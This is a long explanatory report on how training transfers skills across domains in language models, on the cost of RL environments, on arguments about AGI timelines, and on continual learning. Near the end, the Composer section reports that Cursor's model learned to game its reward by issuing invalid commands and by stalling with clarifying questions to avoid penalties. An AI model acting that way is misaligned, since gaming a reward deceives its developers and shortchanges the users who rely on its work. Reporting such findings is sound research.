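Researchers have good evidence that skills transfer between similar tasks. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of reasoning tasks that a program can grade, trained models on some tasks in each category and tested them on others from the same category. The models improved in every category, though some of the early gain came from learning how to format an answer, which is a common complication. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on ordinary problems from MATH-500. Its score rose from 13% to 55% after supervised fine-tuning and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The base model scored low largely because it ignored the required answer template. Fine-tuning fixed that, so the ten-point gain from reinforcement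 learning is better evidence of transfer than the 42-point gain from fine-tuning.

Results across subjects are mixed. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) examined models trained only on mathematics, code or both. On average they gained 11.08% on maths tasks and 5.82% on code, but lost 0.27% on tasks that depend on specialist knowledge. Training on knowledge-heavy reasoning did help with maths and code. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that maths, code and science all improved after training in other subjects, while logic, simulation and questions about tables mostly needed direct training. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports much the same for logic and puzzles. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found the least transfer. Maths training barely helped with programming or science, and it made larger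 models worse at zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house.

Pretraining heavily covers the subjects in which models improve so easily. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the model already has deep knowledge of these subjects and that reinforcement learning brings it out, even when the practice problems come from other subjects. In that case, a better maths score after science practice comes partly from maths the model already knew, and doesn't show that scientific skills carried over.

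In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. One copy solved competition maths problems, and a program checked its answers. Another replied to chat messages, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored its replies without using a reference answer. The last column of the table gives the length-corrected share of conversations in which a judge model preferred the trained model's reply to a reference reply.

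| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| Maths with an answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

Maths practice raised the programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. But chat practice raised it by nearly as much, and improved maths about as much as maths practice did. The gain therefore probably comes from something the two kinds of practice share, such as working through problems more carefully, rather than from a particular mathematical skill. Just 1,000 prompts produced most of it. Formatting explains little of the improvement, because the share of MATH500 answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

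Training with a reward model improved conversation much more than training with an answer checker. Yin and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner, a model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts from many subjects, and it scored only 30.3% on the conversation test. This result counts against the idea that more training on checkable prompts is enough for every field. It counts less against the accumulation claim, which allows a developer to add a reward model. When the team mixed maths and chat prompts under one reward model, the model kept its maths gains and most of its conversational gains.

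### When practice makes a model worse elsewhere

Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The researchers explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In their simplified model, training changes which strategies the language model prefers, and the change carries over to a new problem x′ as follows:

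p_after(z | x′) ∝ p_before(z | x′) · Πᵢ [p_after(z | xᵢ) / p_before(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ

Here z is a strategy, xᵢ is a training problem, and p is the probability that the model chooses the strategy. The exponent cᵢ measures how much the model's internal representation of the new problem overlaps with that of xᵢ. Suppose the model can either derive a formula or search through every case, and at first chooses each half the time. After training on one problem, it derives a formula for that problem 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. On a new problem with an overlap of 0.5, the odds are the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so the model derives a formula 75% of the time. That helps if the new problem has a neat formula, but if only a search will work, the chance of choosing the right strategy has fallen from 50% to 25%.

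Real solutions show some of this narrowing. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after maths training. On one programming question, the Qwen base model used three strategies in 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search every time. But maths practice helped the Qwen model with BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task that its base model rarely solved. Its first-try success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma's first-try success on the same task fell.

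A developer therefore can't tell from a rising maths score whether the model is getting better or worse in other fields. Training on many fields together should limit any decline, since it reinforces the strategies each field needs, but it protects only the fields included. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the training data, the model improved at programming but not in every field.

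### Kimi K3.1 Pro without the hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a rare comparison of a very large model trained with and without material on one skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro adds much more post-training to Kimi K3, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes joint reinforcement learning in "hundreds of downstream domains". Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training grew. Because anyone can download the model, the company removed security-related data from mid-training and security tasks from reinforcement learning, but kept the general coding tasks.

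According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test that uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code the agent chooses. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The older K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. About five-sixths of the improvement over K3 therefore remained after the removal.

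General coding practice may have carried over to hacking, but the result has other possible explanations. Moonshot removed nothing from the pretraining text, which probably included years of security articles and published exploits, so coding practice may have brought out knowledge the model already had. Its filters for later training may also have missed relevant material, since ordinary software projects are full of discussions about crashes and memory errors. The difference between the two versions also looks small because both scored near the top of the scale with three attempts per task, but the share of failed tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

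General coding skill alone seems unlikely to explain the jump in exploits. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 scored 55.95%. That rise is small next to the jump in exploits, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. K3 is also a counterexample to easy transfer. British and American government institutes tested it and ranked it above the previous best open-weight model for cyberattacks, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it could not solve the hardest exploit levels. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. The Decoder suggests that K3's developers may have trained it on another model's output, which would pass on only the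 skills shown in that output.

Even if coding practice explains the whole result, the skills carried over to a neighbouring field, because writing an exploit is a kind of programming. To rule out earlier knowledge as an explanation, a developer would also have to remove security text from the pretraining data and retrain the base model.

### Simple programs in unfamiliar languages

A stricter test takes a skill the model certainly has and changes only the setting. In *Position*, a paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked models to write very simple programs in two obscure languages. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a strip of memory cells and change them. A Befunge program is laid out on a two-dimensional grid. The tasks included printing a two-letter word, sorting five items and computing a factorial, all of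 which the models could easily do in Python. Each prompt contained the language's complete rules and worked examples.

The models averaged 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. Giving them ten examples instead of one raised Brainfuck scores by only about four points. In Befunge, several models printed words correctly more than 90% of the time, but none scored above 2% on factorials or Fibonacci numbers. OpenAI's o1, the only model trained extensively with reinforcement learning for reasoning, did far better than the others in Brainfuck, but it sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time.

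Newer models did no better on a harder version. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems and tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on them in five obscure programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the obscure languages, even when an interpreter reported the model's errors over five rounds. Giving the models three worked examples raised scores by less than one point on average. Python appears in about 685,000 public GitHub repositories, compared with about 2,000 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. The obscure languages are also awkward by design (Shakespeare programs take the form of a play), so low scores reflect the languages' difficulty as well as their unfamiliarity.

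Within months, agents with better tools produced different results. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let six agents edit files and run their programs in four obscure languages. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, usually avoided writing the obscure language themselves. They wrote a program in a familiar language that generated the obscure code, then tested and corrected it. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Escape Unfamiliar Languages* (2026) says an experienced developer would do the same. The six agents scored between 73% and 80% on a standard software test, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 36 points in the obscure languages. For six scores to vary that much, the highest and lowest must be at least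 65 points apart, so the best agent scored at least 65%.

That is strong evidence of useful transfer. The agents applied a general method, building a tool and checking its output, to languages that developers have little reason to train for. Under an economic definition of AGI, the workaround counts as success because the customer gets a working program. It counts for less under Chollet's definition if the agent still can't write the new language directly. The large differences among the agents also suggest that ordinary coding tests are a poor measure of how well a model adapts.

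### Reward from the beginning

Han and colleagues blame their results on next-token prediction. A model trained on "5+3=8" and "2+1=3" can lower its loss by learning that an equals sign tends to follow the second number, without learning addition. They think pretraining leaves models with many such shortcuts, which later reinforcement learning can't easily undo.

The paper instead proposes reward-based pretraining, in which a model learns to reason by trial and error from the start. Because an untrained language model would almost never earn a reward, training would begin with artificial tasks that use very few tokens and gradually get harder. The reasoning network would handle only a short stretch of text at a time and look up facts in a separate memory, so that it could apply the same reasoning to new subjects.

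Han and colleagues tested part of the idea on 9×9 Go. A program trained only by reward won every game against one that imitated expert players. It won 66% or 92% of games against a program that first imitated experts and then received reinforcement learning, depending on the strength of a penalty that kept that program close to its imitation training. The researchers acknowledge that both approaches could reach the same standard of play without the penalty and with unlimited training. The penalty was therefore a greater handicap than starting from imitation. The results for o1 and the later coding agents weaken the case further, since those systems began with ordinary pretraining and still adapted better than their predecessors.

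### Famous theorems and ordinary prose

By late 2026, AI's best results in mathematics were far ahead of its work in many other fields. AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, and in November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Dwarkesh Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson had answered, correctly, that it would be one more benchmark.

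Abilities are uneven even within mathematics. Sanderson points out that in 2024 AI solved the Olympiad's geometry problem in nineteen seconds with a brute-force method but struggled with the two combinatorics problems and missed a gold medal. Sanderson also speculates about what form a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, unproven at the time, might take. It might connect existing fields, as a chance conversation once connected the hypothesis to the physics of atomic nuclei. Finding such a connection would suit a model with knowledge of every field, and would imply little about its ability to do office work. If the proof instead required a large new theory, Sanderson would be surprised to see the ability behind it confined to mathematics.

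Patel and Sanderson expect AI to find it harder to invent a concept than to prove a theorem. The academy rejected the young Évariste Galois's papers on what became group theory, and mathematicians took about a century to agree on its value. Developers can't wait that long to reward a model in training. Writing has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Sanderson thinks models can tell a B essay from an A essay, but not an A essay from something people would choose to read. A developer who used such a model as the judge would train the writing model only to the level of an A essay.

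We would expect this uneven profile if transfer were limited, since full transfer from mathematics would have improved the other skills too. But human experts are also uneven, and many great mathematicians write badly. A clearer difference is that people need much less practice than models to learn something new.

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, describes progress as piecemeal. To improve a model in one programming language or a niche of healthcare, a laboratory has to find or generate data for that niche and prepare it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers build many simulated environments in which it repeats a narrow set of tasks. Ng contrasts this with a typical person, who has read and practised far less yet can handle a wider range of tasks. The laboratories' spending on environments fits his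 account of piecemeal progress.

Ng nonetheless expects rapid progress to continue, because piecemeal work adds up and models do generalise to some degree. This is close to the accumulation claim, but with a longer timeline. Ng rejects the idea that language models will reach AGI within a few years and predicts "many more years of hard work". Transfer seems to have become somewhat stronger since then than Ng describes, judging by the coding agents that generate their own obscure code.

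### Tasks that a model can repeat

A common explanation for AI's strength in mathematics and code is that a program can check the answers. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel argued that this is only half the explanation, because a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts cheaply, in parallel and from the same starting point. Patel used this to explain why computer use, meaning the operation of ordinary websites and applications, had improved more slowly than coding although its results are just as easy to check.

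Developers can tell what worked when every attempt starts from the same point. For example, a developer can copy a code repository a thousand times and set an agent to work on each copy. If one agent succeeds and another fails, the difference must come from what they did. On a real shopping site, prices, stock and page layouts change between attempts, and the site blocks automated visitors, so an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to its choices.

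Many attempts are needed because, as Ord observed, each one provides little information. Suppose one way of completing a purchase works 55% of the time and another 50%. An experimenter would need about 770 attempts at each to measure that difference with 95% confidence. That could take an afternoon with copies of a website, but nobody could do it with real companies, where each attempt takes years.

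Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes an earlier version of the argument, from November 2025, that an environment must be "resettable", "efficient" and "rewardable". Mathematics meets all three conditions unusually well. Sanderson imagines a program that adds to a library of formally checked proofs for ten years without anyone checking on it. A trial lawyer's work meets none of the three conditions, because each case is different, takes months, and may depend on a judge's mood.

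Computer use is an imperfect test of the theory. Patel acknowledges that models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Patel also expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build accurate copies of common applications. Such improvement would support the theory, because the tasks can already be checked and the copies would make them repeatable. Court cases, elections and new businesses would still not be repeatable, because nobody can copy them.

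### Learning to act from varied practice

Many people at the leading laboratories expect practice to carry over even to those fields, as it did with language models. Earlier programs each did one job, such as translating or playing chess, but learning to predict the next token in text on a wide range of subjects produced a single model that could do many jobs. Training in varied environments might likewise teach a model to act well in many fields. A model that practises in only a few environments can learn a separate trick for each, but the habits that keep working across thousands of environments are general ones, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking the result and recovering from a mistake. Patel accepts that agents have learned such habits, like stopping to search a whole codebase again, because those steps led to success in training.

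The comparison with text is weak in one respect, because the web covers elections, lawsuits and businesses that people write about, whereas a collection of environments leaves out whatever developers can't simulate. Supporters can answer that pretraining already supplies knowledge of elections, so the environments only have to teach a model how to act on it. That answer works if most of what a good campaign manager knows is written down. Patel doubts that such training would enable a model to give Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning a Senate seat in 1948 than he gave himself, but calls this an open empirical question.

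Patel sees a discouraging sign in a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when users give it long ones. If skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, Patel argues, they are unlikely to carry over from office exercises to building a company. Patel admits this may read too much into the remark, and it probably does, because Amodei was describing how much text a model can handle at once. Developers can extend that limit with further training, as the Olmo team did. An agent can also work for weeks within a short context if it keeps good notes.

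A developer could test the optimistic view by leaving whole fields out of training and measuring whether performance in them keeps rising as it adds training environments in other fields. Moonshot has done something like this for one field, but that field is closely related to programming, and Moonshot left it out of only the later stages of training.

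## Does having to train each skill in advance show that general AI is far off?

Developers pay for practice tasks in skills as ordinary as filing an expense report, because today's models don't learn such things on the job as a new employee does. In December 2025 Dwarkesh Patel argued that this spending is a sign that AGI is not close. The spending is good evidence that current models lack this ability but poor evidence of how long they will lack it, because a developer that expected models that learn much better within a few years would have nearly the same reasons to buy the tasks now.

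### Patel's dilemma

By AGI, Patel means a system that could completely automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The argument has five premises:

1. Developers are training particular skills into models in advance, such as using Excel.
2. Either models will soon learn on the job, directing their own learning, or they won't.
3. If they soon will, training each skill in advance is pointless.
4. If they won't, AGI is not near.
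5. Developers understand their own prospects and wouldn't spend so much on something pointless.

It follows that AGI is not near. Patel states the first four premises and assumes the fifth when he treats the laboratories' actions as a clue to what they expect. He needs the fifth because the laboratories might otherwise be wasting their money.

Patel points out that people don't have to practice in advance with every piece of software they might need. He illustrates the difference with a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he notes that the model would have to learn how macrophages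 look on slides prepared in this particular laboratory's way, and that someone would then have to build another training pipeline for the biologist's next small task. This would take more effort than it saved. Patel thinks every job is full of such tasks, which vary between workplaces and from day to day, so no fixed set of skills can automate even one job.

He sees the same lack in robotics. A person with very little training can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough. Because no AI learns that quickly, companies have to go into a thousand different homes to collect examples of picking up dishes and folding laundry.

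Patel drew on Beren Millidge, whose *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* compares the present effort to expert systems, the leading commercial AI of the 1980s, which stored specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules. Developers now pay specialists for worked examples of their reasoning and train models to imitate them. Millidge likens a recent model to a child whose parents have drilled it from birth for one exam, and an older model to a child from the jungle. The drilled child scores far better, though both have the same aptitude. Millidge takes the need for so much drilling as a sign that the core of learning is still missing, and thinks covering every human skill this way would be extremely slow and expensive. This evidence moved Millidge only "slightly" towards a later date for general AI.

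Training a model skill by skill resembles building an expert system more in the effort required than in the results. An expert system could apply only the rules its makers had written, whereas a model trained on examples also improves at related tasks. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on chat raised maths and programming scores.

### The market for practice tasks

In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered prices from 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. The table also includes the website price from Kourabi and Dylan Patel and a rate recruiters advertised in October, from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

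| What a developer pays for | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One practice task with its grader | usually $200–$2,000 |
| Computing to train on one task | about $2,400 |
| An hour of a lawyer's time | up to $400 |

Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Copies of websites are a small part of the total. Kourabi and Dylan Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, but 300 would cost only $6 million at the usual price of $20,000 each.

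Far more money goes on expert labour. Mercor, a company that recruits lawyers, doctors and researchers to write and grade training material, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports this figure from a financial document that The Information described. About 91% of the revenue came from model developers, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. By June it was taking in money at a rate of $2 billion a year. In July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds RL environments, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026).

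Other figures suggest a market of at least several billion dollars a year. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, on services that go well beyond environments. Adding these figures could count the same money twice, because one company's spending is another's revenue.

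Computing costs far more than data. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses in the August 2026 podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* that the leading companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. He also doubts that hiring more experts explains why training environments have improved so much since 2024. He suggests that developers learned which environments to build and used AI to do much of the building.

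Patel replies that Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a maker of training environments, and that a small input can be indispensable. Oil is about 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. That is true of oil as a whole, but Greenblatt is talking only about the last two doublings of expert-made data, without which he thinks progress would have been much the same. If he is right, developers depend on experts less than their spending suggests, and the resemblance to expert systems is weaker than Millidge thought.

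### Teaching a skill once and copying it

A developer can teach a model a common skill once and give every user a copy of the trained model. If a replica of Slack built for training costs $300,000 and a million deployments use what the model learned from it, the replica costs 30 cents per deployment. Even a model that learned as fast as a person would need some time with Slack and would make mistakes while learning, so teaching it beforehand could still be cheaper. The third premise is therefore too strong, because advance training would still be useful if models learned better, though less necessary.

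Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals. But he argues that people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company, and that models have no reliable and efficient way to learn that part.

Rough arithmetic suggests that Millidge's worry about expense is exaggerated for skills that many employers share. The US government's occupational database lists 18,797 work tasks. If a model needed 100 practice tasks for each one, and each practice task cost $1,000 plus $2,400 of computing, the whole list would cost about $6.4 billion. That is a third of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for the year. However, even testing models on the whole list is a long way off. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that the 29 public benchmarks in its index cover only 924 of the tasks, about 5%.

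But if 10,000 employers each needed their own version of everything, the bill would be $64 trillion. Patel puts the world's annual wages at more than $50 trillion. The actual cost would be much lower, because no employer needs the whole list and skills carry over between similar workplaces. Local versions of tasks, like the biologist's slides, would still account for the vast majority of it.

### Selling office skills in the meantime

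Patel also uses what the laboratories buy to infer what they expect. He argues that a company that only wanted to automate AI research wouldn't need to teach its model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides. But the laboratories also want customers. One founder told Barber and Denain that they concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and predicted that office workflows would "explode" in 2026 for that reason.

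In the February 2026 podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive says the company's revenue grew from about $1 billion to $9–10 billion in 2025. At that scale, $1 billion spent on environments for training AI to do office work might pay for itself within about a year. If so, the purchase would make sense even if the company were certain that a much better learner would arrive the year after.

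Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, sees a good chance that the field will solve on-the-job learning within one or two years. Yet Kourabi and Dylan Patel describe Anthropic as an aggressive buyer of training environments and often a new supplier's first customer. A sceptic could reasonably give more weight to these purchases than to a chief executive's optimism, but a company that was unsure of the date would also buy environments in case its forecast was wrong.

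In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), on LessWrong, Mowshowitz offers the simpler explanation that reinforcement learning on more tasks clearly works and learning on the fly doesn't yet. Mowshowitz also asks what would happen to anything a model learned on the job if the model were reset every two months.

Patel agrees that the companies want skills that customers will pay for, and he takes this as a sign that they don't expect models to learn those skills unaided. That is a reasonable inference about the period in which the purchases have to earn back their cost, but not about the next decade.

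### Practice at learning

Amodei denies that Anthropic is trying to teach its models every skill. He says its training environments are meant to produce general ability, as varied text did in pretraining. GPT-1 learned mostly from fiction and generalised poorly to other writing. GPT-2, which learned from a much wider range of web pages, could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, in effect doing a crude linear regression on figures it had never seen.

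Patel asked why companies would then pay to train models on particular products such as Slack. Amodei would speak only for Anthropic. The purchases can't answer the question, because a model trained on a copy of Slack can learn both Slack and more general habits of office work.

Greenblatt proposes training models to learn quickly. Developers would build a huge number of environments in which an agent starts out knowing little about its situation and has to learn from feedback before its resources run out. An agent that became good at this might learn an engineer's job at the chipmaker TSMC without having trained on chipmaking. If that worked, advance training would produce a model that learns on the job, and the third premise would fail completely.

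Greenblatt sees early signs of this in software. After an hour with a large codebase, a current model may understand it as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Anthropic's models of 2024 and early 2025 perhaps reached the understanding a person has after a day. These are informal estimates, and software is a favourable case because, as Patel told Amodei, a codebase serves as a written memory of the job, which few other jobs have. Patel's doubts about whether practice carries over to politics and business apply to quick learning too. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, disputes an earlier step in Patel's argument, the assumption that AI learns a skill only if developers have plenty of checkable examples of it. Mowshowitz thinks this is wrong even for current models.

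A reader replied to Patel's essay that a large group of agents could learn on the job even if no single model did. The group would notice a skill it lacked, build environments for it and train on them. The group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting data. If AI could do this cheaply, training a classifier for one laboratory's slides might become worthwhile after all. The reader accepted that the method wouldn't work for tasks that can't be repeated, such as winning a war.

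### How far a long list of skills could go

Brandon Wilson argues in *Schleppy AGI* that a long list of trained skills may be enough for large effects without human-like learning. "Schleppy" means laborious, and Patel uses it to describe building a separate training pipeline for every small part of a job. If Wilson is right, AI could transform the economy before it meets Patel's definition of AGI, and the fourth premise would matter less.

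OpenAI's GDPval test gives some evidence that models can do much professional work with skills trained in advance. It contains more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return for a fictitious person, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's. Kourabi and Dylan Patel reported in January 2026 that experts judged GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than the professional's about 71% of the time. But each task comes with instructions and supporting documents, so the test leaves out most of what an employee learns over months in one workplace.

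Amodei thinks that broad training, together with what a model can read while it works, is enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue. He notes that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. Patel responds with the example of his video editors. He still hires people for this work, and they spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. When he asks a model to find the best clips in a transcript, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't help it improve over time as he could an employee.

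Greenblatt argues that AI could transform the world without mastering jobs of that kind if it became extremely good at research and at designing chips, factories and robots. Patel compares this to arriving in the 18th century able to build steamships, telegraphs and machine guns. Someone with those skills could change the world without knowing how to win over Parliament.

If most jobs are like the video editors', the fourth premise still holds for AGI as Patel defines it, because a system that couldn't learn what the editors learn could hardly automate 95% of knowledge work. But the premise doesn't imply that the effects of AI will stay small until AGI arrives.

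### What the spending shows about dates

In 2018, developers were still building a separate system for each language task. This was good evidence that no single model could yet do them all well, but it didn't show how long that would last, and GPT-3 arrived only two years later.

Suppose a forecaster thinks models are equally likely to match people at learning on the job in three years or in fifteen. If it will take fifteen years, developers would almost certainly buy practice tasks now, say with a probability of 99%. If it will take three, they would probably still buy them, say with a probability of 90%, because the tasks also bring in revenue. Seeing the purchases should then raise the forecaster's probability for the later date from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. The purchases are stronger evidence against a breakthrough within months, because a developer that expected one would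 doubt that the tasks could earn back their cost in time.

A change in what developers buy would be more informative. If models began learning office software on the job, developers should lose interest in buying training data for it. There was little sign of this by late November 2026, when Osawa reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia the following year.

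Patel has since treated how well models learn and how soon general AI will arrive as separate questions. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he forecast AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main reason was that he now expected AI to automate AI research. A year earlier, he had found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI. Eleven days after making the forecast, he still maintained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

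## Can repeated retraining replace learning on the job?

Repeated retraining already improves one widely used coding assistant several times a day, but only at skills that many of its users need. A new employee also learns how a particular workplace does things, often from a few examples. Retraining doesn't yet do this well, because each update needs far more experience than a single job provides, and a long series of updates tends to damage what the model already knew. In 2026, researchers made progress on limiting this damage, but less on reducing the amount of experience needed.

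### Context, notes and weights

A model can hold what it learns in its context or in its weights. The context is the text it is working on, including the user's instructions, any documents and its own earlier steps. The weights are the parameters that training adjusts. If a user tells the model that the company's invoices need a purchase-order number, it can follow the rule for the rest of the session because the sentence is still in its context. After the session, the model loses the rule unless the software saves it as a note or a developer trains it into the weights.

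Learning in context is quick but takes up a lot of memory. For every token in the context, a model stores intermediate results in the KV cache. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* calculates this memory use for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which stores 320 kilobytes per token. In training, the same model fitted 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, or about 0.075 bits per token. The context therefore holds about 35 million times as much information per token. At 320 kilobytes per token, a context of about 440,000 tokens takes up as much memory as all the model's weights.

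Patel thinks the heavy compression in the weights is useful beyond saving space, because it forces a learner to keep general lessons and drop the details. Patel observes that people who can recall random tables of numbers years later often struggle with abstractions and metaphors.

Notes are a cheaper way than retraining to carry lessons from one session to the next. Lambert, who regards continual learning as a matter of managing context well, points out in Interconnects that reasoning models have become much better at using their context, even on unfamiliar puzzles such as those in the ARC-AGI benchmark. Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the page to another student who has never played. His objection is strongest for skills that people can't easily put into words, such as the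 biologist's ability to recognize macrophages, and weaker for a rule about invoices, which fits easily in a note.

### A new Composer every five hours

The software company Cursor has built a loop that puts lessons from use into the weights of its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the loop works. Daily Dose of DS dates the description to March 2026, and Charlie O'Neill used the loop as an example in Patel's September discussion.

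The cycle begins with a version of Composer already in use. Cursor's software records how users respond to Composer's work, for example whether they keep an edit or send an annoyed reply. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse at anything the tests cover. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting again. If not, the company discards it, according to 张's account of O'Neill's remarks. The cycle takes about five hours.

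The speed matters because reinforcement learning works best on-policy, meaning that the model being trained is the one that produced the data. With month-old data, many of the rewards would be for choices that the current version no longer makes. Jackson and colleagues say this would make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

They turned to real users because a simulated environment can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. In a controlled comparison on Composer 1.5, the loop raised the rate at which the model's edits stayed in the code by 2.28%, and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. These are useful but modest gains for a model that already worked.

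Composer also learned some bad habits from the loop. Cursor at first threw out examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second habit by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. A human employee can also pick up bad habits, but Composer's reached every user of the new version within hours.

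All users share one set of weights, which is the main difference from learning on the job. Patel notes that Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective of predicting which edits users will accept. A firm with 500 programmers who each respond to 200 suggestions a day would produce 100,000 examples a day and need eleven years to match one day of Tab's data. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, so they evidently think much less data might be enough for some purposes. They also expect agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result, which will make feedback rarer but more informative.

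### Why new training damages old skills

Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on something new badly damages earlier abilities. It happens because a network uses the same parameters for many skills. For a small update, the effect on an old skill is roughly

change in old loss ≈ −η · (g_old · g_new)

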